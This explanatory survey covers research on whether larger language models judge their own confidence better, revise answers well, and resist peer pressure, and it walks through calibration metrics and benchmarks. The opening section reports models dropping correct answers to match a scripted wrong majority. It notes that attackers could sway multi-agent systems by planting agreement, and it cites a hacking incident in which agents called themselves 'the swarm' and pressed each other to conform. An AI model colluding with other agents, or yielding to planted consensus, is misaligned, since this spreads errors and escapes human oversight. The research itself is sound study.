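# Model size, self-assessment and peer influence in language models

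## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text. Most tests of such models count right answers. A smaller body of research examines how much confidence a model states in its answer, whether reviewing the answer improves it, and whether the model keeps it when others disagree. A recurring question in this research is whether larger models do any of this better than smaller ones.

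A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly on its own. The experimenter then repeats the question with a prompt that lists the answers of seven other participants, all naming the same wrong option, and the model switches to that option. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) ran trials of this kind in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, using 12 models with downloadable weights and nine tasks, from a text version of a line-matching test to logic puzzles. They call it conformity when a model drops the answer it gave alone for the same wrong answer its peers gave. The peers are the other participants, whose answers are scripted. Conformity occurred in 13.3% of trials on average, and in 6.7% when the prompt told the model to reason step by step first.

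These rates matter because developers now build systems in which several models write code together, share out a research project or debate a question, with one model's output feeding into another's input. If a second model accepts a wrong answer, a third sees two models agreeing on it. Soffer and colleagues warn that errors can cascade in this way, and that attackers could shift a whole group by planting agreement. They also cite an investigation of the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The investigation reported that agents called themselves "the swarm" and pressed one another to conform. Cheap systems tend to use small models and skip the reasoning step that halved conformity in these tests. Developers have to decide whether a larger model is worth its price, and they need more than an accuracy score to do so.

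### Three abilities that can come apart

A model judges its own answers well if it puts more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. In self-revision, it changes its answer without any outside opinion, ideally from wrong to right. Its private answer is the one it gives before it sees anyone else's. A model deals well with peers if it keeps a right private answer when the consensus is wrong and gives up a wrong one when the peers are right.

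A model that doubts its answer may not know a better one. It may put only 30% confidence in a wrong answer and still have no better candidate among the three remaining options. A model can also be willing to revise without having good judgement. If it changes half its answers at random, it will turn some wrong answers into right ones (beneficial revision) and some right ones into wrong ones (harmful revision), and we can tell whether its accuracy improved only by counting both.

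A model can get a perfect score for resisting peer influence by ignoring all its peers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier (2026)* points out that a study with only wrong peers cannot distinguish such a model from one that weighs the peers' answers and rejects them. The two models behave differently only when the group is right. Responding well to peers also requires estimating how reliable they are, which self-assessment does not cover.

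### Monitoring and control

Metacognition, a term from psychology that is much older than language models, means keeping track of the quality of one's own reasoning and acting on it. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition for language models; many researchers use the word for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. The word can describe a model's behaviour without implying that the model experiences anything.

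The stricter sense goes back to Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, who studied how people learn and remember. They divide a thinking system into an object level, which does work such as memorising a list, and a meta-level, which holds a running picture of how that work is going. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information about the object level. Through control, it makes the object level start, continue or stop something. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Control provides no information about the object level, so a system needs monitoring as a separate component, logically independent of control even where the two go together in practice.

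A student preparing for an exam repeats this loop many times. They decide how well they need to know each item, study one, judge how well they have learned it, and compare that judgement with the target. If they fall short, they spend more time on the item or try another strategy; otherwise, they move on. The judgement is monitoring, and the decision to stop studying the item is control.

Either can fail, and the outcome alone may not show which. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would get it 100% right, but they later recalled only 49%. They may have been wrong to feel sure. Nelson and Narens suspect that such judgements sometimes draw on short-term memory, which has gone by the time of the test. Or they may have stopped studying before they felt sure.

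In the same chapter, Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds as data to explain. An early astronomer looked through a telescope and trusted the view, but a specialist in optics examines the telescope to learn where it distorts, and they take the specialist's approach. A model's statement that it is 90% sure should be treated the same way, as an output, and researchers have to measure how well it tracks right answers.

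Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, carried the scheme over to 20 language models. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it. The score is a difference between two rates:

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong answer) − P(withdraw | right answer)

A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a Δ of +30 points. A model that keeps all its answers, or withdraws all of them, scores zero. Accuracy was a poor guide to Δ. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, ranked first for accuracy but ninth for Δ, while Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for Δ. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on five tasks, although all its answers were correct on four of them.

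Five other models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. Cacioli calls this consistent with monitoring without control. It is just as consistent with no monitoring, since this kind of data can reveal monitoring only when a model acts on it.

### Why people follow a group

The experiments with peers also have a precedent in research on people. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, the psychologist Asch (1956) placed one student in a group and asked each member in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length. The others, usually seven to nine people, were secretly working with Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials, they all named the same wrong line, which differed from the standard by three quarters of an inch or more, and the student answered next to last. People who judged the lines alone were wrong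 less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a majority were wrong 36.8% of the time on those 12 trials.

Individual students varied widely around that average. About a quarter never yielded, and a slightly larger group went with the majority on eight or more of the 12 trials. Most answers were still right, which Asch took as evidence that the lines themselves had the strongest influence on what students said.

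Asch's first report, from 1951, gave a conformity rate of about 32%, which fell to about 5.5% when one ally gave the correct answer. Soffer and colleagues use these figures as their human benchmark. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reported a somewhat smaller effect, with an ally reducing errors to one fourth of the usual number. The number of opponents mattered only up to a point. Participants erred on 3.6% of trials with one opponent, 13.6% with two, 31.8% with three, and 37.1% with seven.

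The basic effect has held up. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) found an error rate of 33% among students in Bern, and 25% when they paid the students for correct answers. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 44 strict replications, in which the average error rate was 25%.

Comparing the models' 13.3% with these numbers does not show that models conform less than people, because Asch chose a task that nearly everyone gets right alone, while the models' tasks included hard ones. The ally effect also did not carry over to the models. When Soffer and colleagues assigned the participants to groups and added a correct ally from the wrong majority's own group, conformity barely changed (16.4%, against 16.7% where the majority shared the model's group).

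People yielded for more than one reason. In interviews after the experiment, some told Asch they had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right, and some said they had not wanted to spoil his results. All of those who yielded underestimated how often they had done it. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) named the two motives informational influence, which means accepting what others say as evidence about reality, and normative influence, which means conforming to what others expect.

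To separate the effects of social pressure and information, Deutsch and Gerard varied the pressure. Students went through two series of line judgements, each with 12 misleading trials. They averaged 7.08 conforming errors when face to face with the others, and 5.92 when answering by push-button behind partitions. When students behind the same partitions competed as a group for theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47. Pressure therefore matters a good deal, but students still made a fair number of errors when there was little of it, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed to information. That explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because many of the students had not realised that their answers were anonymous.

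Among students behind partitions, those who wrote nothing down first made an average of 5.92 errors, those who first wrote their own answer on an erasable pad made 3.90, and those who wrote it on paper made 1.37. If anything similar holds for models, a test that asks for a private answer first and leaves it in the conversation may itself make the model harder to sway.

Following informational influence can be good reasoning, depending on how much evidence the peers' agreement provides. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is rightly 80% confident in one, which is odds of 4 to 1. Seven peers, each right 70% of the time and working independently, all choose the other. Their agreement multiplies the odds on their answer by (0.7/0.3)⁷, or about 377, which makes it the favourite by roughly 94 to 1, so the model should switch. But if the seven are copies of one model that make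 the same mistakes together, their agreement is only as informative as one peer's answer. The factor is then 2.3, and the model should keep its original answer.

Do models show both kinds of influence? In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six recent models to fill a blank in a sentence 100 times. The models included versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4. They then offered each model pairs of words and told it that other participants had all chosen the word it favoured less. With ten participants, the less favoured word gained 49 percentage points if the model had already produced it some of the time. A word the model had never produced, but which was close in meaning to its favourite, gained 30 points. A word far in meaning gained nothing, whereas a few of Asch's students yielded even when the lines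 differed by seven inches.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call the first case informational and the case of never-produced words closer to normative, and they add that the labels don't imply any feeling of social pressure. The second label is weaker because a near-synonym that didn't appear in 100 tries may still be plausible to the model, in which case the group is again resolving uncertainty. Since several words can fit such a blank, a shift in this experiment is not necessarily an error.

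### What "scale" can mean

In the strictest sense, scale is the number of parameters in a model, which are the values that training sets. This can mean either all the parameters or only those used for each piece of text, because some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, is different from model size. For a conventional model, it is roughly six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. By that rule, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and training one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³. The second model is almost nine times larger but takes less compute to train.

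When a company does not publish parameter counts, researchers use product tiers, such as OpenAI's nano, mini and full-size models, as a proxy for size. The tiers are probably in the right order, but nobody outside the company knows how far apart they are in size or what else differs between them. Model generation is an even less reliable proxy. A newer model usually has new training data and is trained to follow instructions with new methods, so a comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 is at least as much about date as about size.

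Isolating the effect of size requires models of the same generation, with the same data and the same later training, that differ only in their number of parameters. Outsiders cannot arrange this comparison for closed models, because the training is secret. They can do so with open models, but it is easy to get wrong. Cacioli reports that in Alibaba's Qwen family, the withdrawal score on one task fell steadily as model size rose from 80 billion to 235 billion to 480 billion parameters. However, the largest model is specialised for programming and the other two are general-purpose, so the last drop may have to do with that specialisation.

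Even in a clean series, larger models generally answer more questions correctly on their own. Soffer and colleagues found less conformity where the solvability of the task, meaning the share of questions a model answers correctly alone, was higher. Deutsch and Gerard had similarly predicted that people are easier to influence when they are less certain. A larger model may therefore yield less often just because it is unsure about fewer questions, even if it handles uncertainty no better than a smaller model.

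Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent claim about size. Their benchmark, *MEDLEY-BENCH*, scores how 35 models revise their views alone and among peers. They conclude that larger models within a family are better at evaluation (assessing the quality of reasoning) but show no consistent gain in control (adjusting their own position accordingly). However, their series of Gemma models, Google's open models, mixes three generations, and their GPT series runs from GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5.4, so size changes along with generation in the comparisons that support the claim.

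## Measuring a model's confidence, and whether it improves with size

To test whether larger models judge their own answers better, researchers need to know whether each answer was right and how confident the model was in it. They can check correctness against an answer key. They can measure confidence in four ways, which can give different figures for the same answer.

### Four ways to get a confidence figure

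A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can simply look up the probability of the letter B. For an answer several tokens long, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the logarithms of the token probabilities:

confidence = (1/L) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

L is the number of tokens in the answer, and each term is the log-probability of one token given the tokens before it. The result is close to zero when every token was nearly certain and becomes more negative as the wording becomes less predictable. Cacioli calls this a measure of fluency because it depends on the phrasing as well as the fact. For example, when asked who the first US president was, a model may put nearly all its probability on the right person but split it between "Washington" and "George Washington".

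Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the phrasing problem by adding a second question. They let the model answer freely, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A).

Many companies don't let outsiders see token probabilities, so researchers often ask the model to state a percentage. That works with any model, but the figures are coarse. Cacioli cites an experiment by Dai (2026) in which more than 78% of the responses on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers. According to Liu and colleagues, a 0–20 scale produced more informative figures in the same experiment.

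The last method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If 15 of 20 answers match, the confidence is 75%. This takes 20 times as much compute as asking once. It also measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same misconception every time will look certain.

Small changes to the prompt also affect measurements of confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better when the prompt asked for a guess together with the probability that it was correct. Measured calibration shifted at least as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree because their prompts differ, and it is risky to compare a small model from one paper with a large model from another.

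### What the scores measure

The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. A score of zero is perfect. Most studies use ten bins. Some make the bins equally wide and others put the same number of answers in each, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

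The Brier score works on single answers. With pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. The score combines calibration and discrimination, which is useful for producing a single ranking but makes it hard to tell why one model did better than another.

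AUROC measures discrimination alone. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(conf_right > conf_wrong) + ½ P(conf_right = conf_wrong)

If a model gave confidences of 90% and 70% to its two right answers and 80% and 40% to its two wrong ones, the right answer would have the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC would be 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving them all would change the model's calibration but not its AUROC.

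Four invented models show how far these scores can diverge.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Always 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Always 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 95% when right, 60% when wrong | 80% | 0.16 | 0.07 | 1 |

A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

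Suppose the two models that always say 95% are a small and a large version of the same product. Calibration error falls from 0.35 to 0.05 between them only because the large model is right more often, which brings its accuracy closer to 95%. The drop doesn't show better self-assessment, since both models still claim 95% confidence when they are wrong. The Brier score also improves without any change in self-assessment. For a model with constant confidence c and accuracy a, it equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a), and here both terms shrink as accuracy rises.

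The last row adapts an example from Cacioli. This model has a worse ECE than the one whose confidence is always 70%, but a user could identify every wrong answer from its confidence scores.

Its calibration would also be easy to fix by reading "95%" as certainly right and "60%" as certainly wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that any correction that keeps the confidence figures in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Using 200 questions per task to fit the correction, Shen reduced the calibration error of a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters from 0.687 to 0.030 on school science questions, while its AUROC stayed at 0.516. So a user with some labelled questions can fix poor calibration without changing the model, but fixing poor discrimination requires changing the model or how the user obtains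 the confidence figure. AUROC is therefore more useful than calibration for judging whether size helps.

### Correcting for task performance

AUROC depends partly on accuracy, because a better model makes different mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort small models' answers into right and wrong more easily than large models' answers. A large model judging its own answers has to detect subtler errors, so its AUROC could stay the same even if its judgement had improved.

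Psychologists have a measure that tries to correct for this. It starts from tasks with two possible answers, such as saying whether a faint tone was there. They score performance on the task as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is how often a person says yes when there was a tone, the false-alarm rate is how often they say yes when there wasn't, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. A person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.

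Meta-d′ is then the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce confidence ratings that separate right from wrong answers as well as this person's ratings did. The ratio of the two is the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If the person with a d′ of 2 has a meta-d′ of 1.5, their M-ratio is 0.75, which means their confidence carries less information than their performance on the task would allow. With an M-ratio of 1, their confidence would carry as much information as their performance allows. Two models with very different accuracy could in principle have the same M-ratio, so it looks like the right measure for comparing models of different sizes.

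It doesn't work for open questions, though. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no yes-or-no decision with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Cacioli used the M-ratio for such questions in an early version of the study and later dropped it. Forcing open questions into the formula means computing d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, which pushes the ratio towards 1 whatever the model does. The replacement comes from information theory:

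meta-I = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the model's confidence. I(correct; confidence) is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. A model that always reports 95% confidence scores 0, and a model whose confidence reveals every error scores 1.

Cacioli applied it to four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of randomness, for a total of 224,000 answers. On the trivia questions, confidence (here the averaged log-probability) removed 30% of the uncertainty for the base version of Llama 3 and 15% for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 was the most accurate of the four models, at 62.7%, and Llama 3 base was the least accurate, at 47.8%.

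An earlier version of the study reported a perfect inverse relationship between a model's accuracy and how informative its confidence was. Cacioli has withdrawn that claim. The program that marked the answers had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With better marking, the rank correlation with accuracy is −0.80 on the trivia set and zero on a second set of questions. The −0.80 is weak evidence, because with four models a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, a third of the time. Liu and colleagues' survey still relies on the version that used the M-ratio, including its claim that AUROC and the M-ratio rank models in opposite orders. In the corrected study, AUROC and the new measure rank the four models identically.

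These models are too close in size to show an effect of size, yet their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. A researcher comparing one small and one large model from different developers could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of scale. The marking error could also distort such a comparison, because a larger model that writes longer answers would lose points for the same reason.

### The early evidence favoured larger models

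*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that among question-answering models of up to 11 billion parameters, the larger ones were usually both more accurate and better calibrated. Researchers at the time expected larger models to be worse calibrated, because larger image classifiers had been.

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, then ran what is still one of the best-controlled comparisons. They tested four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all trained in the same way on 850 billion tokens each. These were base models, which are trained only to continue text and not to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and the largest model's probabilities were close to its rate of success. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy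 and calibration much worse, even in the 52-billion-parameter model.

The accuracy effect probably doesn't explain all of this. The models' probabilities could vary from question to question, unlike a constant 95%, and Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable link between a model's accuracy and its calibration across the tasks in their largest collection. However, they were comparing tasks, and the relevant comparison here is between model sizes.

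Some of their other evidence is weaker. They compared a model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on only the answers it approved, meaning those it gave a P(True) above 50%. The second figure was higher, and the gap grew with size, which they took as a sign that self-evaluation improves faster than answering. But the gap can grow without any improvement in self-evaluation. Suppose a model approves 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If it answers 10% of the questions correctly, 31% of the approved answers will be right, a gain of 21 points. If it answers 40% correctly and its approval rates stay the same, 73% will be right, a gain of 33 points.

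The Brier score was misleading in the opposite direction on programming problems. Kadavath and colleagues point out that small models almost never solved these problems, so a small model could get a good score by rejecting everything, and the score did not improve with size.

Their strongest evidence on discrimination comes from training models to predict, before seeing any answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model, counted how many were right, and trained an added output to predict that share. They call this output P(IK), for "I know". In the 52-billion-parameter model, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On other kinds of task, the same trained output scored 0.928 for plain arithmetic, but only 0.687 for writing short programs, 0.624 for school mathematics problems and 0.606 for completing stories.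 The AUROC on unfamiliar tasks generally rose with model size. Since AUROC does not improve just because a model is right more often, this supports the view that larger base models can assess themselves better, at least after training to do so.

The assistants people use have had further training, usually including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes them more likely to give responses that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues tested such a model in a quick extra experiment and found its calibration very poor. The training had concentrated its probabilities on the answers that earn the most reward, which made it look far too confident. Dividing the log-probabilities by 2.5 before converting them back to probabilities largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, this adjustment turns a 95% probability into about 76%. So the training had mostly distorted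 the scale of the model's confidence, and its probabilities still contained information about which answers were likely to be right.

That repair requires access to the probabilities. It does not address the percentages that an assistant states in words. Most users see these stated percentages, and much of the recent research measures them.

### Comparing sizes within one family

Liu and colleagues found that existing studies generally associate larger size with better metacognition, but they warn that the data are limited. Most come from models below 9 billion parameters or commercial models of unpublished size, and the tasks differ between studies. Comparisons within a model family are more useful, and several have appeared in the past year or so.

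Shen's study is the clearest on stated percentages. It tested 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,271 school science questions and 617 questions built around common misconceptions. The Qwen2.5 results on the science questions come close to the invented example of the model whose stated confidence is always 95%.

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
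|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

Calibration error fell by 95% from the smallest model to the largest. Yet the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets of questions. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a nearly fixed level of confidence, not because larger models hedged more.

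In the Qwen family, AUROC rose with size on both the science questions and the misconception questions (from 0.477 to 0.629 on the latter), so the larger models had a small but real advantage. The largest model's AUROC of 0.655 on the science questions is a weak basis for deciding which answers to trust, and it is uncertain by roughly 0.05 either way because the model gave only about 100 wrong answers. Results for the other families were less encouraging. In Llama, AUROC stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 at every size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC on them was 0.509, about what random confidence figures would give. Its AUROC on the misconception questions was higher, at 0.640.

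*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern on mathematics problems, using newer Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Without extra training, accuracy rose with size from 26.8% to 44.0%, while AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.640. After reinforcement learning with a common method called GRPO, AUROC rose slightly with size, from 0.782 to 0.820. At 8 billion parameters, training raised AUROC by 0.18, several times more than any difference between sizes. Each model had only one training run, so the small differences could be due to chance, but the effect of training is too large and consistent for chance to explain.

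In another study, the direction of the size effect depended on the score used. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compared models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller models had lower calibration error, but the larger ones had better (lower) Brier scores. These results are compatible. For example, a large model that is right 90% of the time and always says 70% has a calibration error of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.13. A small one that is right 60% of the time and always says 55% has a lower calibration error, 0.05, but a higher Brier score, 0.24. When the models in the study stated their confidence in words, the two smaller ones averaged about 99%, while the 70-billion model was, if anything, underconfident. Behaviour therefore differed clearly with size, but lower stated confidence does not by itself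 mean that a model can tell which of its answers are wrong.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) used repeated sampling to measure models' confidence in their answers to questions about medical images. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their calibration error and AUROC did not improve with size.

Some studies do find that size helps. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how well confidence estimates hold up when the wording varies. After adjusting the scores so that each family was compared only with itself, it found a mild improvement with size that was often inconsistent between methods and models. It also mostly confirmed the older finding that larger models do better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) estimates confidence from how often a reasoning model hedges and checks its work in the text it writes before answering. AUROC rose from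 0.775 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.841 for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model, and the confidence percentages that models stated also generally improved with size. The trend may be clearer here than in Shen's study because the range of sizes is much wider. But the smallest and largest models come from different developers, and Cacioli's four models, all of a single size, differed from each other by more than this rise.

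On this evidence, larger models are reliably more accurate, which makes them look better calibrated. Their discrimination improves in only some families and tasks, and usually modestly. The trend can also reverse, at least on a narrow task. Liu and colleagues cite work by Sha and colleagues on manipulating digits, in which the smallest reasoning models of some families had the best discrimination, possibly because the longer reasoning of larger models is harder to assess.

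### Knowing oneself or knowing what is hard

A model can have a good AUROC even if its confidence reflects nothing specific to its own abilities. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a model can score well by being less confident on those. A person who had read a lot about language models could identify them too. Identifying generally hard questions is enough for many purposes, but not for choosing which of several models should handle a question, because that depends on what each model can do.

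Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate the two. They tested 20 models, including versions of Claude up to Sonnet 4.5, GPT up to 5.2 and Gemini up to 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. These covered general facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming, with between 421 and 1,000 questions each. Before a model attempted a question, they asked it whether it could answer, yes or no. On five of the benchmarks, when a model had succeeded with the help of background text, they also asked it afterwards whether it could have done so without the text.

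Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If the models' self-assessments are accurate, a model that reports it can answer a question should do better on it than one that reports it can't. They measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 when the more confident model always does better and 0 when there is no relationship. The average τ was 0.037 on a set of general facts, 0.025 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.072 on another.

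Even these small values mostly reflected differences in overall ability. A weak model that always says no looks well informed next to a strong model that always says yes, even though neither assesses individual questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only pairs with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except the second mathematics set.

The signal in that exception came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, with a median τ of 0.129, and was not significant when both models were of the same type. It arose because the reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, had often solved it first and then reported how it went. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. A trial attempt is a good basis for confidence when someone only wants to know whether to trust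 an answer, but it doesn't help them decide whether the question is worth attempting.

If models mainly share a sense of difficulty, other models' opinions should predict a model's success as well as its own opinion does. They generally predicted it better. Moran and Whiting picked a typical model for each benchmark, asked it 20 times whether it could answer each question, and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. For Claude 3 Haiku on the general facts benchmark, this predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.622, while the average opinion of all the models predicted it with 0.750. For GPT-4o on the second mathematics set, the figures were 0.630 and 0.742. The only exception was GPT-4o on a test of general academic knowledge, where its own opinion and the average did about equally well (0.632 and 0.630). Part of the group's advantage may come from averaging, because errors peculiar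 to one model cancel out across 20 models but not across 20 answers from the same model.

A simple statistical model that counted features of the reasoning text, such as hedging words and signs of self-correction, also beat the language model's own yes or no on three of the six benchmarks. On the legal questions, its AUROC was 0.788, compared with 0.474 for the language model's own judgement. The statistical model had an advantage, since Moran and Whiting fitted it to data showing which answers were right. Still, its success suggests that the reasoning text contains information about likely errors that the final yes or no leaves out.

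Kadavath and colleagues had looked for the same distinction four years earlier and did find weak evidence that a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, with the same design but different training data, on the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was slightly higher on the questions that only it could answer. Model A's was 46% on its own 650 questions and 41% on model B's 826, while model B's was 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's.

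The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured self-knowledge differently. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on thousands of examples of what each model could do, so it could draw on information inside the model that a yes or no answer might not express. Moran and Whiting tested models without extra training and asked for one yes or no per question, a coarse measure that could miss an effect of a few points. If these models have individual self-knowledge, it is weak, and asking for it in words recovers little of it.

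Moran and Whiting did not compare model sizes, so whether larger models have more self-knowledge remains open. Their results do affect how to interpret studies that report a better AUROC in larger models, because a better sense of what is hard for models in general would also raise AUROC.

Research on whether models can predict their own success at tasks is also mixed. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Barkan and colleagues in which leading models predicted their success better than chance. The predictions did not improve as the models became familiar with a task, and reasoning models predicted no better than others.

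### Guessing and declining to answer

A confidence figure is one way for a model to show uncertainty. Another is to say that it doesn't know. The best-known measure of this for current models is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a firm that runs independent tests of AI systems. It consists of 3,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and models may decline to answer. The firm calls its main measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

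hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer.

Rates vary widely among leading models. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, both at their high-effort settings. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at the same time and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

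These figures do not rank the models by knowledge. The firm also publishes a net score that adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores questions a model declined to answer. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. Combined with the rates above, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Carbon has the higher net score because it declined more questions.

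These rates also don't measure calibration, because nobody asks the models how confident they are. A model could attach "I am only 30% sure" to every uncertain answer, be right about 30% of those, and still have a rate of 100% because it never declined. The rate can also improve when a model declines questions it could have answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its rate is 50%, because it answered 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If it also declined 20 of the questions it would have got right, its rate would drop to 33% (20 of 60), but the model would be less useful.

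This explains an odd result from an earlier version of the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, and the low rate only shows that it almost never guesses.

When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that accuracy correlated with the number of parameters, while a low hallucination rate was a separate strength. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best accuracy at the time, but according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it gave a wrong answer in 88% of the cases where it did not give the right one. A developer can change this rate from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.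 The change in training is a more likely cause than size, although OpenAI does not publish the size of either model.

Models of similar size and knowledge can also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each correctly described 38.8% of the people, places and things in the test. Llama declined far more often, so it gave false descriptions of 30%, compared with 59% for Gemma.

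To test whether a model declines the right questions, researchers have to count both the questions it answers but should decline and the answerable ones it declines. *Know2Guess* (2026) does this by mixing answerable questions with ones that a model should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but it also declined 36% of the answerable ones. The newer Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have and only 6% of the answerable ones. The gap between the two rates grew from 64 to 87 points, with hardly any change in model size.

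## Asking a model to reconsider its answer alone

A model that has some information about which of its answers are doubtful can withdraw those answers, replace them, or pass the questions to someone else. To find out whether models do this, researchers offer them these options and check whether they use them on the right questions.

### What a good result looks like

In the simplest test, the model reviews its answer and then gives a final one. The result is good if the model fixes more answers than it makes worse. MEDLEY-BENCH includes this kind of review, with a checklist.

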